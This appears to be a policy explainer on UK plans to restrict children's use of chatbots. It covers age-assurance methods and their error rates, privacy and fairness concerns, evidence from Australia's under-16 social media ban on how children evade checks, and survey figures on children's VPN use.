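| No sexually explicit features on other chatbots without proof of age | Under 18 | Policy only | Announced 15 June 2026, no start date |
| Compulsory breaks | Under 18 | Policy only, with length and frequency undecided | Announced 15 July 2026, no start date |
| Action on harmful mental health advice, including possible bans on some services | Children, with no exact age given | Under consideration | Announced 15 July 2026, no start date |
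| Ban on all chatbots | None | Not planned, though ministers reserve the right to do more | Ruled out for general-purpose chatbots on 15 June 2026 |
| Ban on social media accounts | Under 16 | Regulations awaiting Parliament's approval | Due to start 26 May 2027 |

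## How can a chatbot tell that a user is under 16?

A chatbot company can be fairly sure that a user is over 16 if the user agrees to prove it with a passport, driving licence or bank account. Otherwise, the company has to estimate the user's age from their face or from how they use the chatbot. These estimates are often wrong by two years or more. That hardly matters for users who are 9 or 40, but it could let a 15-year-old past a ban on under-16s or block a 17-year-old.

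The government's planned limits on chatbots apply up to 18 rather than 16. More age-check methods work at that age, and a mistake does less damage. A 19-year-old mistaken for 17 will mostly have to put up with breaks, whereas a 17-year-old mistaken for 15 would have lost access to ChatGPT under a ban.

### Ofcom's assessment of checks at 16

In its July response, the UK government said it had asked Ofcom to report by October on how a company could reliably establish that someone was over 16. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, found four methods suitable for checking that someone is over 16, compared with seven for 18. Ofcom wrote it for the social media ban, but a chatbot company could use the same methods.

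| Method | What the check uses | Suitable at 18? | Suitable at 16? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-ID matching | A document and a live selfie | Yes | Yes | The user has no document |
| Digital ID service | An identity the user has already proved | Yes | Yes | The user had no document to set it up with |
| Banking check | The age on a bank's records | Yes | Yes | The user has no account |
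| Facial age estimation | A selfie | Yes | Yes, ideally with a second check | The estimate is wrong by several years |
| Mobile network check | The phone company's records | Yes | No | It shows only whether the user is an adult |
| Credit card check | A valid card | Yes | No | Under-18s cannot have one |
| Email-based estimation | Where else someone has used the address | Yes | No | It shows only whether the user is an adult |
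| Inference from activity | Behaviour on the service | Not on Ofcom's list | Only to catch children who got past another check | It needs time and is often wrong |
| Typing in a birthdate | The user's word | No | No | Anyone can lie |

The list is shorter because credit cards, mobile network checks and email checks can each prove only that a user is 18 or over, according to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ofcom also judged parental consent ineffective as an age check. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* rules out debit cards because banks issue them to children.

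Ofcom used the same four criteria at 16 as at 18, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026):

- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age under laboratory conditions.
- Robustness is how well it holds up outside the laboratory, for example on a cheap phone in a dark bedroom, or when somebody tries to fool it.
- Reliability means that the results are consistent and come from trustworthy evidence.
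- Fairness means that the method does not work much worse for some groups of people than for others.

A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A bank's record of a customer's birthdate is very accurate, but the customer may not be the person using the phone.

None of the criteria has a minimum score. Companies in the industry asked for one, and Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* reports that Ofcom replied that numerical thresholds "may play a role" over time. Two chatbot companies could therefore both claim to meet the standard while one let through twice as many children as the other, and parents could not easily find out which one it was.

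### Checking a record of the user's age

In photo-ID matching, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the birthdate and checks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a live selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document. A liveness test, such as asking her to turn her head, helps confirm that the camera is pointing at a real person, not a picture. The process establishes her exact age, but whoever runs the check also sees her name and document.

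A digital ID service checks a person's age once and then confirms it to other companies. A girl who has just turned 16 could show her passport to such a service in May and use the result to open a chatbot account in June. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), quoting the Guardian, gives the Young Scot card as an example. This works only if companies accept each other's checks, and they generally did not when Ofcom asked them about it in December 2025, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026).

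For a banking check, the user chooses her bank, logs in and agrees to let it confirm her age. In the version for adults, the bank confirms only whether she is over 18, without sharing her birthdate or any other information, as Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* explains. A version for 16 would work the same way, except that the bank would confirm whether she is at least 16. About 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds in the UK have a bank account, according to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026).

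The methods that work only for adults also rely on somebody else's records. British mobile networks block adult websites by default and lift the block for customers who show they are 18, so a company can ask the network whether the block is off. Credit cards work because lenders do not give them to children. In an email check, software looks at where else the person has used the address, and using it with a mortgage lender and an electricity supplier would suggest an adult. But a 16-year-old and a 12-year-old would look much the same in all these records.

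The larger chatbot companies can probably afford to run checks. Most companies that built their own systems and gave Ofcom UK figures put the set-up cost in the tens of thousands of pounds. Smaller services, age-check suppliers and campaigners told Ofcom the burden could be disproportionate for small firms, although few gave figures. This could be a problem for companion apps, many of which come from small developers.

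### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation requires less information about the user than a passport check. The user takes a selfie, and software trained on many photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. The company lets the user in if the estimate is above a set threshold. The software does not need the user's name or have to recognise them.

Facial age estimation is the method on Ofcom's list that British children are most likely to have encountered. The 32 services that Ofcom examined offered it more often than any other method, and it was the one children most often remembered. Those services completed more than 69 million age checks of all kinds between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On average, the checks classed 57.8% of the people who completed them as adults. That figure is sometimes useful for comparing services,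 but it is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the people who failed were children.

It is hard to tell from a face whether someone has turned 16. Some 14-year-old boys already shave, and some 17-year-olds could pass for 13. These differences between teenagers of the same age can be larger than the change in one teenager's face between 15 and 17. Ofcom warned in October that age estimates can be several years out around the age of 16, Love Ballymena reports.

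The US standards institute NIST tests this software independently and published results for six programs in 2024. The most accurate was off by an average of 3.1 years on photographs from visa applications, down from 4.3 years for the best program tested in 2014. Those photographs showed people of many ages, so the average is a poor guide to the error for 15-year-olds. Newer software may be more accurate.

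### An illustrative example: where to set the pass mark

The number of children who would get through depends on the pass mark as well as the average error. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real product, that the software overestimates ages as often as it underestimates them, and that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Its average error would then be about two years, rather better than NIST's figure.

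The chance that someone passes is:

chance of passing = 1 − Φ((pass mark − true age) ÷ 2.5)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the pass mark is 16, a user aged exactly 15 passes when the software overestimates their age by at least one year, or 0.4 standard deviations, which happens about 34% of the time. A user aged exactly 17 fails when the software underestimates their age by more than a year, which is equally likely.

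The table shows how many users of each age would pass on the strength of the selfie alone.

| True age | Pass mark 16 | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 | 34% | 12% | 1% |
| 17 | 66% | 34% | 5% |
| 20 | 95% | 79% | 34% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 95% |

Raising the pass mark from 16 to 18 cuts the share of 15-year-olds who pass from about 34% to about 12%, but it also raises the share of 17-year-olds refused from about 34% to about 66%. A mark of 21 keeps out nearly every 15-year-old, along with 95% of 17-year-olds and most 20-year-olds. No pass mark avoids both kinds of mistake, and only better software would reduce both at once.

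A high pass mark is more tolerable if users who fail can prove their age in a second check. British shops that sell alcohol use a similar system called Challenge 25, in which customers who look under 25 have to show identification, even though the legal age is 18. Ofcom calls the online version a "challenge age" and recommends it for the social media ban. In the example with a mark of 18, about 6,600 of every 10,000 17-year-olds would fail the selfie check and have to prove their age in another way. Most would succeed, but if the company accepted only passports and driving licences, and about 9% of the 6,600 had neither, some 600 would still be locked out.

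If the software overestimates a 15-year-old's age enough for them to pass on the selfie, the company never asks them for a document, so the second check doesn't catch them. In the example, that is still about 1,150 of every 10,000 15-year-olds. To reduce that number, the company has to raise the mark further, which sends more adults to the second check, or ask everyone for a document from the start.

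Companies have not always taken this advice. Ofcom found five social media services that used face estimation to keep children away from particular content, and four of them had no challenge age. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, objects that Ofcom lets each platform decide how large the buffer should be, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom’s guidance on age checks for porn sites*. A platform that loses money whenever it turns away an adult has a reason to choose a small buffer.

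Some evidence suggests that real software has done worse than the example at this age. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, cites false positive rates (children the software takes for 16 or over) of 25% to 73% among age groups under 16. The figures appear to come from Australia's age assurance trial, which tested products before that country's social media ban.

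Unbiased software with a pass mark of 16 could never pass more than half of the 15-year-olds, so a rate of 73% means that either the mark was lower than 16 or the software tended to overestimate those children's ages. In the second case, with the same spread of errors as in the example, their average estimated age would have to be about 17 and a half. Once a company had measured a bias like that, it could correct it fairly easily by adjusting the estimates or raising the mark, but it could not correct the ordinary scatter in the estimates the same way.

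### Inferring age from how someone uses a chatbot

A company can also estimate age without asking the user to do anything. It starts with the age the user typed in, then uses a statistical model of the account's activity to revise the estimate as evidence accumulates. If the estimate is uncertain, or the user tries to open something for adults, the company can ask for a selfie or a document. Ofcom found four social media services working roughly this way.

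The simplest clue is the age of the account. The government's *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online* says adults may not need a new check for social media if their account is more than 16 years old, or has a credit card or an age-verified email address attached. This will help somebody who joined Facebook in 2008, but it won't help most chatbot users for years. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so none of its accounts will be 16 years old before late 2038. A chatbot that people reach through an older account, such as a Google account, would have an advantage.

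OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to the company's announcement, its model estimates whether a user is under 18, rather than under 16, using the age of the account, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user has given. If the model judges that someone is probably under 18, or if OpenAI is not confident either way, the user gets a version of ChatGPT with more protections. Adults given this version by mistake can leave it by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-checking company.

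The announcement gave no error rates. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know at least what share of under-18s it treats as adults, what share of adults it treats as children, and how long it takes to classify a user. Giving the protected version to users whose age is uncertain is sensible, but it does not help a 15-year-old whom the model confidently classifies as an adult.

Anthropic, which requires users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18, has looked for signs of age in what people write. It said in December 2025 that it flagged accounts whose users said they were under 18 and was developing software to spot subtler signs.

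Conversations could reveal more about a user's age than the likes and viewing habits that social networks use. A girl may mention being in Year 9, or paste in a worksheet with her teacher's name on it. But a teacher preparing the same worksheet will look rather like a 13-year-old, and so may a father who helps with homework from his own account. A boy who types only short factual questions will reveal very little about his age. These cases give reason to expect some mistakes, but only the companies' own tests could show how common they are.

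Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the systems that social networks use. It found that performance varied and that some may have failed to recognise large numbers of children. Even a better model would have to analyse how someone uses the service before it could estimate their age, so it could not keep a child out from the start. That rules out inference as the main check for a companion chatbot that mainly offers sexual role-play, which the government wants to close to under-18s altogether. The delay is less of a problem for compulsory breaks, because a company could give every new user breaks until it had good evidence that the person was an adult.

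Ofcom also had doubts about using inference at 16. Griffiths (2026), in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, wrote for the regulator in June that evidence from Australia did not yet show that inference models could enforce an under-16 ban effectively and privately. Ofcom does see a use for inference after a proper age check, to find under-16s who got past it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, takes a similar view of finding under-13s, and does not accept that inference can make up for a weak or missing age gate.

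### Age signals from the phone or app store

A parent who sets up a phone for a child usually enters the child's birthdate. The operating system or app store can then pass an age range to any app that requests it, so a chatbot company can learn that a user is, for example, 13 to 15 without seeing a birthdate or a document. Apple announced a tool for this in 2025 that lets parents decide whether apps may receive the range. One good check on the phone could replace dozens of separate checks by app developers, including makers of small companion apps who might never build a decent one.

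The age range is only as accurate as the age recorded on the phone. On the day it published its assessment of checks at 16, Ofcom also reported that app stores mostly relied on ages that users had typed in themselves, according to VPNLab.io. If an 11-year-old claimed to be 18 when she set up her account, every app that relies on the phone's signal will treat her as an adult. The signal can also describe the wrong person, for instance when a family shares a tablet. A child who opens ChatGPT in a browser on a school computer may send no signal.

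In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, that may settle how far British companies can rely on these signals. The question is whether device-level checks meet Ofcom's standard, according to *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar* (Burt, 2026). If Ofcom accepts the checks, chatbot companies will have a cheap way to keep adult features from children. If it rejects them, companies could still use the signals to decide which users to check more closely.

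Griffiths suggested that in the longer term a layered approach might work best, with checks at several points, not only when a user opens an account. A chatbot company might begin with the phone's age range and ask for a selfie when someone requests adult features. It could then ask for a document if the selfie was unclear, and monitor later conversations for signs that the user is a child. Each layer would catch some mistakes that the others missed, as long as they did not all depend on the same false birthdate. With more layers, the company would also collect more information about everybody.

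### Privacy

Stanciuc reports that Ofcom expects "many" adults to have to verify their age on social media. If chatbot companies also required age checks, a passport scan attached to an account would link the user's name to their private conversations.

A company can promise to delete the scan, but people have reason to be wary. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. A contractor had been using the images to review appeals about age.

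Companies reply that they can check ages while keeping or seeing little data. Many of the services Ofcom examined said they kept either no personal data from age checks or as little as possible. One pornography service said its contractor held face images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service said it generally kept data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. Two social media services said some checks ran entirely on the user's phone, so no face image reached a server. These are the companies' own descriptions, which Ofcom collected using its legal powers.

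The most promising way to protect users' privacy is to tell the chatbot company only whether someone is over 16. A bank or digital ID service can confirm this without sharing the person's birthdate, and several pornography services told Ofcom that their contractors already passed on only a pass or fail result. The contractor, however, may still see the user's identity document and know which service sent her.

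An age range reveals slightly more than a yes or no. If a phone sends every app its user's age range, such as 13 to 15, the makers of a badly run companion app will also learn which of their users are children. They would learn less if the phone sent only "over 16", and only when it was true, although they could still infer something from its absence.

Companies that infer users' ages say this is less intrusive than asking millions of young people for identity documents. That argument has some force for social media, but chatbot conversations could include a 14-year-old's account of her parents' divorce. She might prefer to show a passport once than have software search her conversations for clues about her age. The signals OpenAI has published are mainly facts about the account and when and how the person uses it. A company that used only this kind of information would intrude less but would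 probably make more mistakes.

Some adults will avoid checks whatever companies promise. Daily visits to about 21,000 pornography sites fell by roughly a third after age checks arrived, according to data that Ofcom analysed. Ofcom thinks reluctance to share personal data explains part of the fall, but the data did not separate adults from children and missed some VPN users. Under the government's plan, adults who refuse a check on a general chatbot may just be given the children's version, so fewer of them may leave.

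### Fairness and people without documents

Face estimation is less accurate for some groups than for others. NIST's 2024 tests found larger errors for women's faces than for men's in almost every comparison, and accuracy also varied with region of birth and image quality. People in a group whose ages the software tends to underestimate will have to produce documents more often, while more children will get through if their group's ages tend to be overestimated. Services told Ofcom that they tested for such differences, and some had retrained their software when they found them.

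People whose age is misjudged by software need a way to challenge the result. Ofcom found that many services offered no appeals process, and that some only let people repeat the method that had just failed. A 20-year-old with a young-looking face may get the same wrong result every time. Only six of the 32 services could tell Ofcom how many appeals had succeeded, which would have given some idea of how often their checks were wrong.

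People without documents have the most to lose from document checks. Love Ballymena reports that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence, and that 94% of people aged 16 and over have at least one. Stanciuc gives the 94% as a share of 16- and 17-year-olds, but that does not fit the 150,000 figure. The UK has roughly 1.6 million people of those ages, so 150,000 is about 9% of them, which would leave 91% with a document.

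Ofcom accepts that people without photo ID will probably have to get some, because documents are the fallback when other methods fail. Most teenagers can do this. In Great Britain they can apply for a provisional driving licence three months before they turn 16, even if they don't plan to drive. But applying costs money and takes some organising, and both may be harder for a teenager in care or with a chaotic home life.

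Bank records are another way to check age, and someone without a passport may well have a current account. The two figures do not show how many teenagers have neither. If teenagers without documents are also less likely to have a bank account, the banking check will help fewer of them than the 90% figure suggests.

The effect of an age check on people who can't prove their age depends on what the check controls. A 16-year-old without proof could lose Instagram when the social media ban begins, and would also have lost ChatGPT under a ban on chatbots for under-16s. Under the government's actual plans, she would keep ChatGPT, with the same breaks as other under-18s. She would be wrongly restricted only from 18, if she still had no accepted proof of age and the company kept treating her as a child.

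## How do children get around age checks, and how often?

About a third of British children aged 9 to 16 say they have got past an online age check, most commonly with a false birthdate or someone else's account. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025, yet most of them were still using the platforms months later. The platforms had never asked many of them to confirm their age, so they had no check to get around. Limits on chatbots could be even easier to avoid, since a child can use some chatbots without an account and run others on a home computer.

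### The main routes

Children can get past an age check with a false birthdate if the company accepts any date the user types, and the false date can keep working for years. If a 9-year-old girl says she is 13, her account will show her age as 16 when she is 12.

A child can also use a brother's, friend's or parent's account. Even if the company checked the owner's age properly, it won't notice the change of user unless it checks again or monitors how the user behaves. Some adults knowingly help by opening an account for a child or completing the check themselves. They may think a particular 15-year-old is mature enough, or will be lonely if all her friends use the service and she doesn't.

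Some children try to fool face-scanning software with make-up or an older person's face. Others use a VPN to appear to be in a country where the check does not apply. Children can also move to a service that does not check ages, which breaks no rule but may leave them less protected.

A safeguard against one way of getting around age checks may not stop another. A passport check stops a child who gives a false birthdate, but only a later check would catch a child who has borrowed a verified adult's account. More frequent checks would catch more of these children, but adults would have to complete them too.

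### What British families report

The most quoted British figures come from a 2026 survey summarised in Internet Matters' *Are children safer online?* (2026). The organisation questioned 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, according to Euronews (2026). The UK government reported in its July response that 32% of the children admitted bypassing age checks. The most common methods were entering a false birthdate (13%) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). Together, these two methods account for at most 22% of children, so at least 10% must have used another method.

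Euronews says the children had bypassed the checks in the previous two months, but the government did not give a time period. If Euronews is right, the share who have ever done it is probably higher than 32%. Of the children, 46% thought the checks were easy to get past. About one in six parents had helped a child get past them, according to Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks*.

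Drawn-on moustaches got most of the attention. One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing one with an eyebrow pencil, and the software estimated his age as 15. That would have got him past an age limit of 13 but not one of 16. The moustache may not have caused the error, because facial age estimation is sometimes wrong by three years without a disguise.

The AVPA, which represents companies that sell age checks, argued in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the figures are less alarming when read carefully, because the most common method was entering a false birthdate. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but a typed birthdate does not count as age assurance in Britain. The 13% of children who used a false one mostly showed that a weak check can be bypassed, though some of the others had got past stronger checks.

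In the government's consultation, 59% of respondents to the parents' survey thought children would try to get around age limits on social media. These parents chose to respond and were predicting what children in general would do, so the figure measures expectations rather than evasion. The Internet Matters survey cannot establish how often children would get around such limits either, because children may hide what they have done or boast about it, and Britain had no legal limit of 16 on social media for them to evade.

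### Australia's ban

Australia provides the main test of an age limit of 16. Its law covers only accounts, so a child may still watch YouTube without one. Surveys of account ownership are therefore a more direct test of the law than surveys of use, which give a better idea of what children still see.

The regulator, eSafety, surveyed parents for *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) and then followed a group of children for *Early days, early insights* (2026). The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at an Australian university also followed teenagers. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) summarises an international team's spring survey of teenagers, and the Max Planck Society's *Social media* (2026) gives the results of the team's June survey.

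| Survey | Who took part | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | January to February 2026 | Children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, children | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban and March to April 2026 | Children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and children using the platforms from 85.9% to 81.5% |
| University of Newcastle | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | Before the ban and three months after | About 85% of under-16s still used the platforms |
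| BFI | 507 teenagers aged 14 to 18 | March to April 2026 | 63.8% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform in the past week |
| Max Planck Society | 792 teenagers | June 2026 | 92% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform in the past week |

The June figure is the most recent and the worst for the ban, but it needs some caution because it is higher than the 87.1% the same team found in the spring among Australians aged 16 to 18, who were free to use the platforms. The June survey may have reached keener users. The researchers reply that compliance also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers aged 14 and 15 who answered both times. This group is small, but its results make it harder to attribute the change to a different set of teenagers.

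The university's study found a modest effect on one age group. Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose by 9% among those over 16. The older teenagers are a rough guide to what might have happened without the ban, so it may have reduced daily use at 14 and 15 by more than the raw fall suggests. But the differences are uncertain because the study had only 408 participants across three age groups. BMJ Group, which published the study, classes it as observational, meaning that it had no randomly chosen comparison group of children exempt from the ban.

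Most children with accounts had not done anything sophisticated to keep them. eSafety asked children who still had an account why they still had it, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children aged 10 to 15 with one |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account gave their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
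| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Children whose accounts still work have no reason to get around an age check, so these figures don't measure how hard children would try if every platform checked properly. If platforms close the easiest routes, more children may turn to more difficult ones, including VPNs. By June, 22% of the teenagers still using the platforms had told the international team that a parent, older sibling or other adult helped them set up a new account after they lost their first.

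eSafety found cases in which platforms made evasion easier by letting under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. In the earlier example of face estimation, a 15-year-old had a 34% chance of being judged 16 or older. Three attempts would raise that chance to about 71% if the errors were independent (1 − 0.66³). The real gain would be smaller because selfies of the same face usually produce similar estimates, but a child could improve her odds with better lighting or an older-looking hairstyle.

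Friends also influence whether teenagers stay on the platforms. On average, the teenagers said they would leave if about two-thirds of their peers did. Half of those surveyed in June had left at least one banned platform but returned when they saw that most others were still using it. Peer influence could help the ban if enough teenagers left together, but 45% thought those who quit were less popular and only 4% thought they were more popular.

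Many platforms enforced Australia's ban poorly, so its results don't show how well a properly enforced ban would work. By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The authorities can seek fines from companies that fail to meet the standard (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). Fines might change the results, and British ministers will hope the same is true of their own ban, which is due to start in spring 2027.

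### Why 4.7 million accounts are not 4.7 million children

Politicians' favourite Australian figure was the number of accounts removed. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* gave the first total in January 2026, covering the first half of December 2025. By March, platforms had blocked more than 300,000 others. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by 6 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta's figure covers the whole year, so adding it to the earlier totals would probably count many accounts twice.

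eSafety itself warned that the 4.7 million were accounts, not users. A 14-year-old who had TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and two forgotten YouTube accounts would count five times. If she opened another and lost that as well, she would count six times. The total can therefore rise because children keep coming back, which is the opposite of what a reader would assume. It also leaves out the children who carry on watching without an account.

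Australia has about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, and the share with an account fell by about ten percentage points in eSafety's survey. That would mean about 200,000 fewer children with an account. The survey has a margin of error, and some of the 4.7 million removed accounts belonged to younger children, but the number of children kept off is much closer to 200,000 than to 4.7 million. Even some of those 200,000 still used the platforms without logging in.

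### What is different about chatbots

A social media ban works by removing accounts, but some chatbots can be used without one. OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without signing up in 2024. If a user has no account, the company has no birthdate to check and little history to infer an age from. It could require everyone to sign in, or it could treat all anonymous users as children. Treating them as children would suit the government's planned limits, because an adult who wanted a quick recipe would hardly notice that sexual features were off. It would not work for an outright ban, because the company would have to turn anonymous adults away.

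Other chatbots are built into products that children use for other things, such as search engines and WhatsApp. A child who uses one may not think of it as getting around a ban. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to apply the age limit to the chatbot within each product, and the company would need to know the age of everyone who used it.

Children also lose less by switching chatbots than by switching social networks. A teenager who leaves Instagram for an obscure rival leaves her friends behind, but any competent chatbot can explain photosynthesis. This makes the planned breaks easy to avoid. A boy whose break starts on ChatGPT could carry on in Gemini without lying about his age. The companies could stop him only by sharing information about who was chatting and when, which would be a large loss of privacy just to enforce a break.

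Nobody else sees a child's conversations with a companion chatbot, so the provider has to work out by itself that she is under age. On a social network, other users can see her posts and report her.

The hardest route to close is running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The most capable ones need expensive hardware, but smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. No company is then able to check the user's age or impose a break, and people also circulate versions with the safety training removed. The government's new powers would not reach a model running offline. Ministers could try to restrict the websites that distribute models, but the files are easy to copy and adults also use them for legitimate work.

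The number of children who run their own chatbots is unknown but probably small, since running one takes more effort than typing a false birthdate and the results are usually worse than a free commercial chatbot's. An outright ban would give more children a reason to learn how. If the rules set limits but left ChatGPT open to them, most children would gain little from running their own, although a teenager looking for sexual role-play would still have a motive.

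Three months into Australia's social media ban, eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, despite fears that children shut out of social media would spend more time with them. The share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. But because so many children had kept their social media, the survey is weak evidence of what they would do if they lost it.

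### The comparison with alcohol

In June 2026 Starmer answered doubts about evasion by pointing out that the country keeps its alcohol laws even though some teenagers drink under age. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that Australia's government made the same comparison in July, after a study found most teenagers still online. In Information Age's *Around 5 million accounts hit by social media age ban*, Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety commissioner, makes the comparison with speed limits instead, saying they are "not a failure because some people speed".

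The reply rebuts the claim that a rule is pointless unless everyone obeys it, but it does not show that a particular rule prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks. There is good evidence that an age limit on alcohol can. Crashes involving young drivers fell when American states raised the drinking age to 21, even though many teenagers kept drinking. Nobody has comparable evidence for age limits on social media or chatbots.

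British alcohol law mainly restricts sellers, and parents may let older children drink at home. The government's online rules would similarly put the duty on companies and would not punish children or parents. But age limits are much easier to enforce in shops than online, as the researchers who ran the Australian surveys point out. A teenager has to find a seller and pay each time she wants a drink, whereas she can reach a website from any device at any hour. If she gets past an age check once, she may keep the account for years.

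Alcohol laws and chatbot bans also differ in what children lose by obeying them. A 15-year-old who cannot buy vodka loses nothing that helps her at school, so an alcohol law can be worthwhile even if it prevents only some of the drinking. A ban on all chatbots would have to prevent more harm to be worthwhile, because children who obeyed it would lose homework help and those who evaded it would be using a version meant for adults. The comparison with alcohol suits a limit on sexual chatbots better, because a child who obeys that limit gives up little of value.

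### What a partly evaded rule can still do

An imperfect limit may stop casual users even if it does not stop determined ones. A 12-year-old who tries a companion app out of curiosity might give up when it asks for a selfie. The limit can also help parents who want to say no. Among Australian parents, the share who felt pressure to conform to what others allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3% after the ban began. The share of children who believed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. This fall was larger than the fall in actual use, and if it lasts, it may matter more to children who are now 8 than to those who already had accounts.

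Evasion can leave parents less aware of what their children do online. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who did not know about this use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some of these parents may have assumed the ban had worked. A parent who believes the law keeps her son off companion chatbots may also stop asking whether he uses one.

To find out whether a rule does more good than harm, researchers would have to count children, not accounts, and record what they do instead of relying on their own reports. Ofcom already measures the internet use of 8- to 14-year-olds, as its *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* explains, and could use earlier results as a baseline. Researchers would also need to compare groups, such as teenagers just under the age limit and those just over it, before and after the rule began. If harmful conversations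 fell only among the younger group, and those children had not moved to worse services, the rule would have helped even if many children got around it. If both groups changed in the same way, the rule probably would not have helped.

Britain plans to do some of this for social media. The Wellcome Trust will fund independent studies, involving tens of thousands of teenagers, of how the ban affects mental health. For chatbots, the government has mentioned attitude surveys, which could show whether parents like the new breaks. Those surveys would not show whether children take the breaks.

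## Should children's use of VPNs be restricted?

The evidence so far does not justify an age limit on VPNs. About a quarter of British 11- to 17-year-olds have used one, mostly for reasons other than getting past an age check. To keep children out, VPN companies would have to check the ages of their adult customers too. Websites can deal with much of the problem by checking every visitor whose location is in doubt. The government decided against a limit in July 2026, partly for these reasons. It may have to reconsider after May 2027, when the social media ban will give children a new reason to use VPNs.

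### How a VPN gets past an age check

Every device on the internet uses an IP address, a number that other computers use to send replies to it. Broadband and phone companies hold these numbers in blocks, and a website can look up a visitor's number in a database to find its country. When a 15-year-old in Leeds opens a chatbot's website at home, the site finds a British address and applies the British rules.

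If a child turns on a VPN and picks a server in Amsterdam, the app on her phone encrypts her request and sends it there. The server passes the request on under its own Dutch address, so she appears to the chatbot company to be in the Netherlands. The reply comes back the same way. Her broadband company can tell that she is using a VPN but generally not which sites she opens, so a VPN can also get her past a school filter or a court-ordered block.

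Some companies block UK visitors instead of checking their ages. Ofcom accepts this "geoblock" as a way to protect people in the UK, but a VPN gets past it just as easily.

If a company asks every new user in the world for proof of age, a child in Leeds can't avoid the check by using a VPN to appear to be in Amsterdam.

| Whose age the company checks | What a VPN does for a British 15-year-old |
|---|---|
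| Visitors with a British address | She avoids the check |
| Accounts opened in Britain | It does not help with her old account, but she may avoid the check by opening a new one through the VPN |
| Visitors from any country with an age limit | She avoids the check only if she picks a country without a limit |
| Every user | It does not help her |

As more countries set limits, children will have fewer places to connect through a VPN to avoid them. A child using a server in Sydney would come under Australia's rules, and from July 2027 one using a server in Los Angeles might come under California's two-hour daily limit on chatbots. A company could prevent children from avoiding limits this way by applying one rule worldwide, but it would then have to check adults' ages in countries whose laws do not require it.

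### How many children use VPNs

Five organisations have published recent survey figures. *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025), by the British online safety charity Childnet, reports polling by Opinium. The government commissioned *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) from BMG Research. The others are Ofcom, Internet Matters and the industry body VPN Trust (2026), which used a YouGov survey.

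| Survey | Children | When | Share who had used a VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | 1,000 aged 9 to 17 | October to November 2025 | 8% in the past year |
| Childnet | 2,018 aged 8 to 17 | November 2025 | 21% ever |
| Ofcom | Aged 11 to 17 | March 2026 | 25% in the past six months |
| BMG Research | 2,299 aged 11 to 17 | May 2026 | 26% ever, 22% in the past three months |
| VPN Trust | 2,558 aged 11 to 17 | Published July 2026 | 14% in the past year |

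The figures from Childnet, Ofcom and BMG roughly agree. VPN Trust's figure is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's, because a question about a whole year should produce a higher figure than one about six months. The gap probably comes from differences in the samples or the wording of the questions.

Ofcom reported in July 2026 that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN, whereas BMG found 31%. The higher figure probably does not describe 16- and 17-year-olds in general. Ofcom attributes it to its research on proving age to access pornography, and according to Ofcom's *Experiences of Age Assurance, Use of VPNs* (2026), that survey covered people who said they had looked at pornography online.

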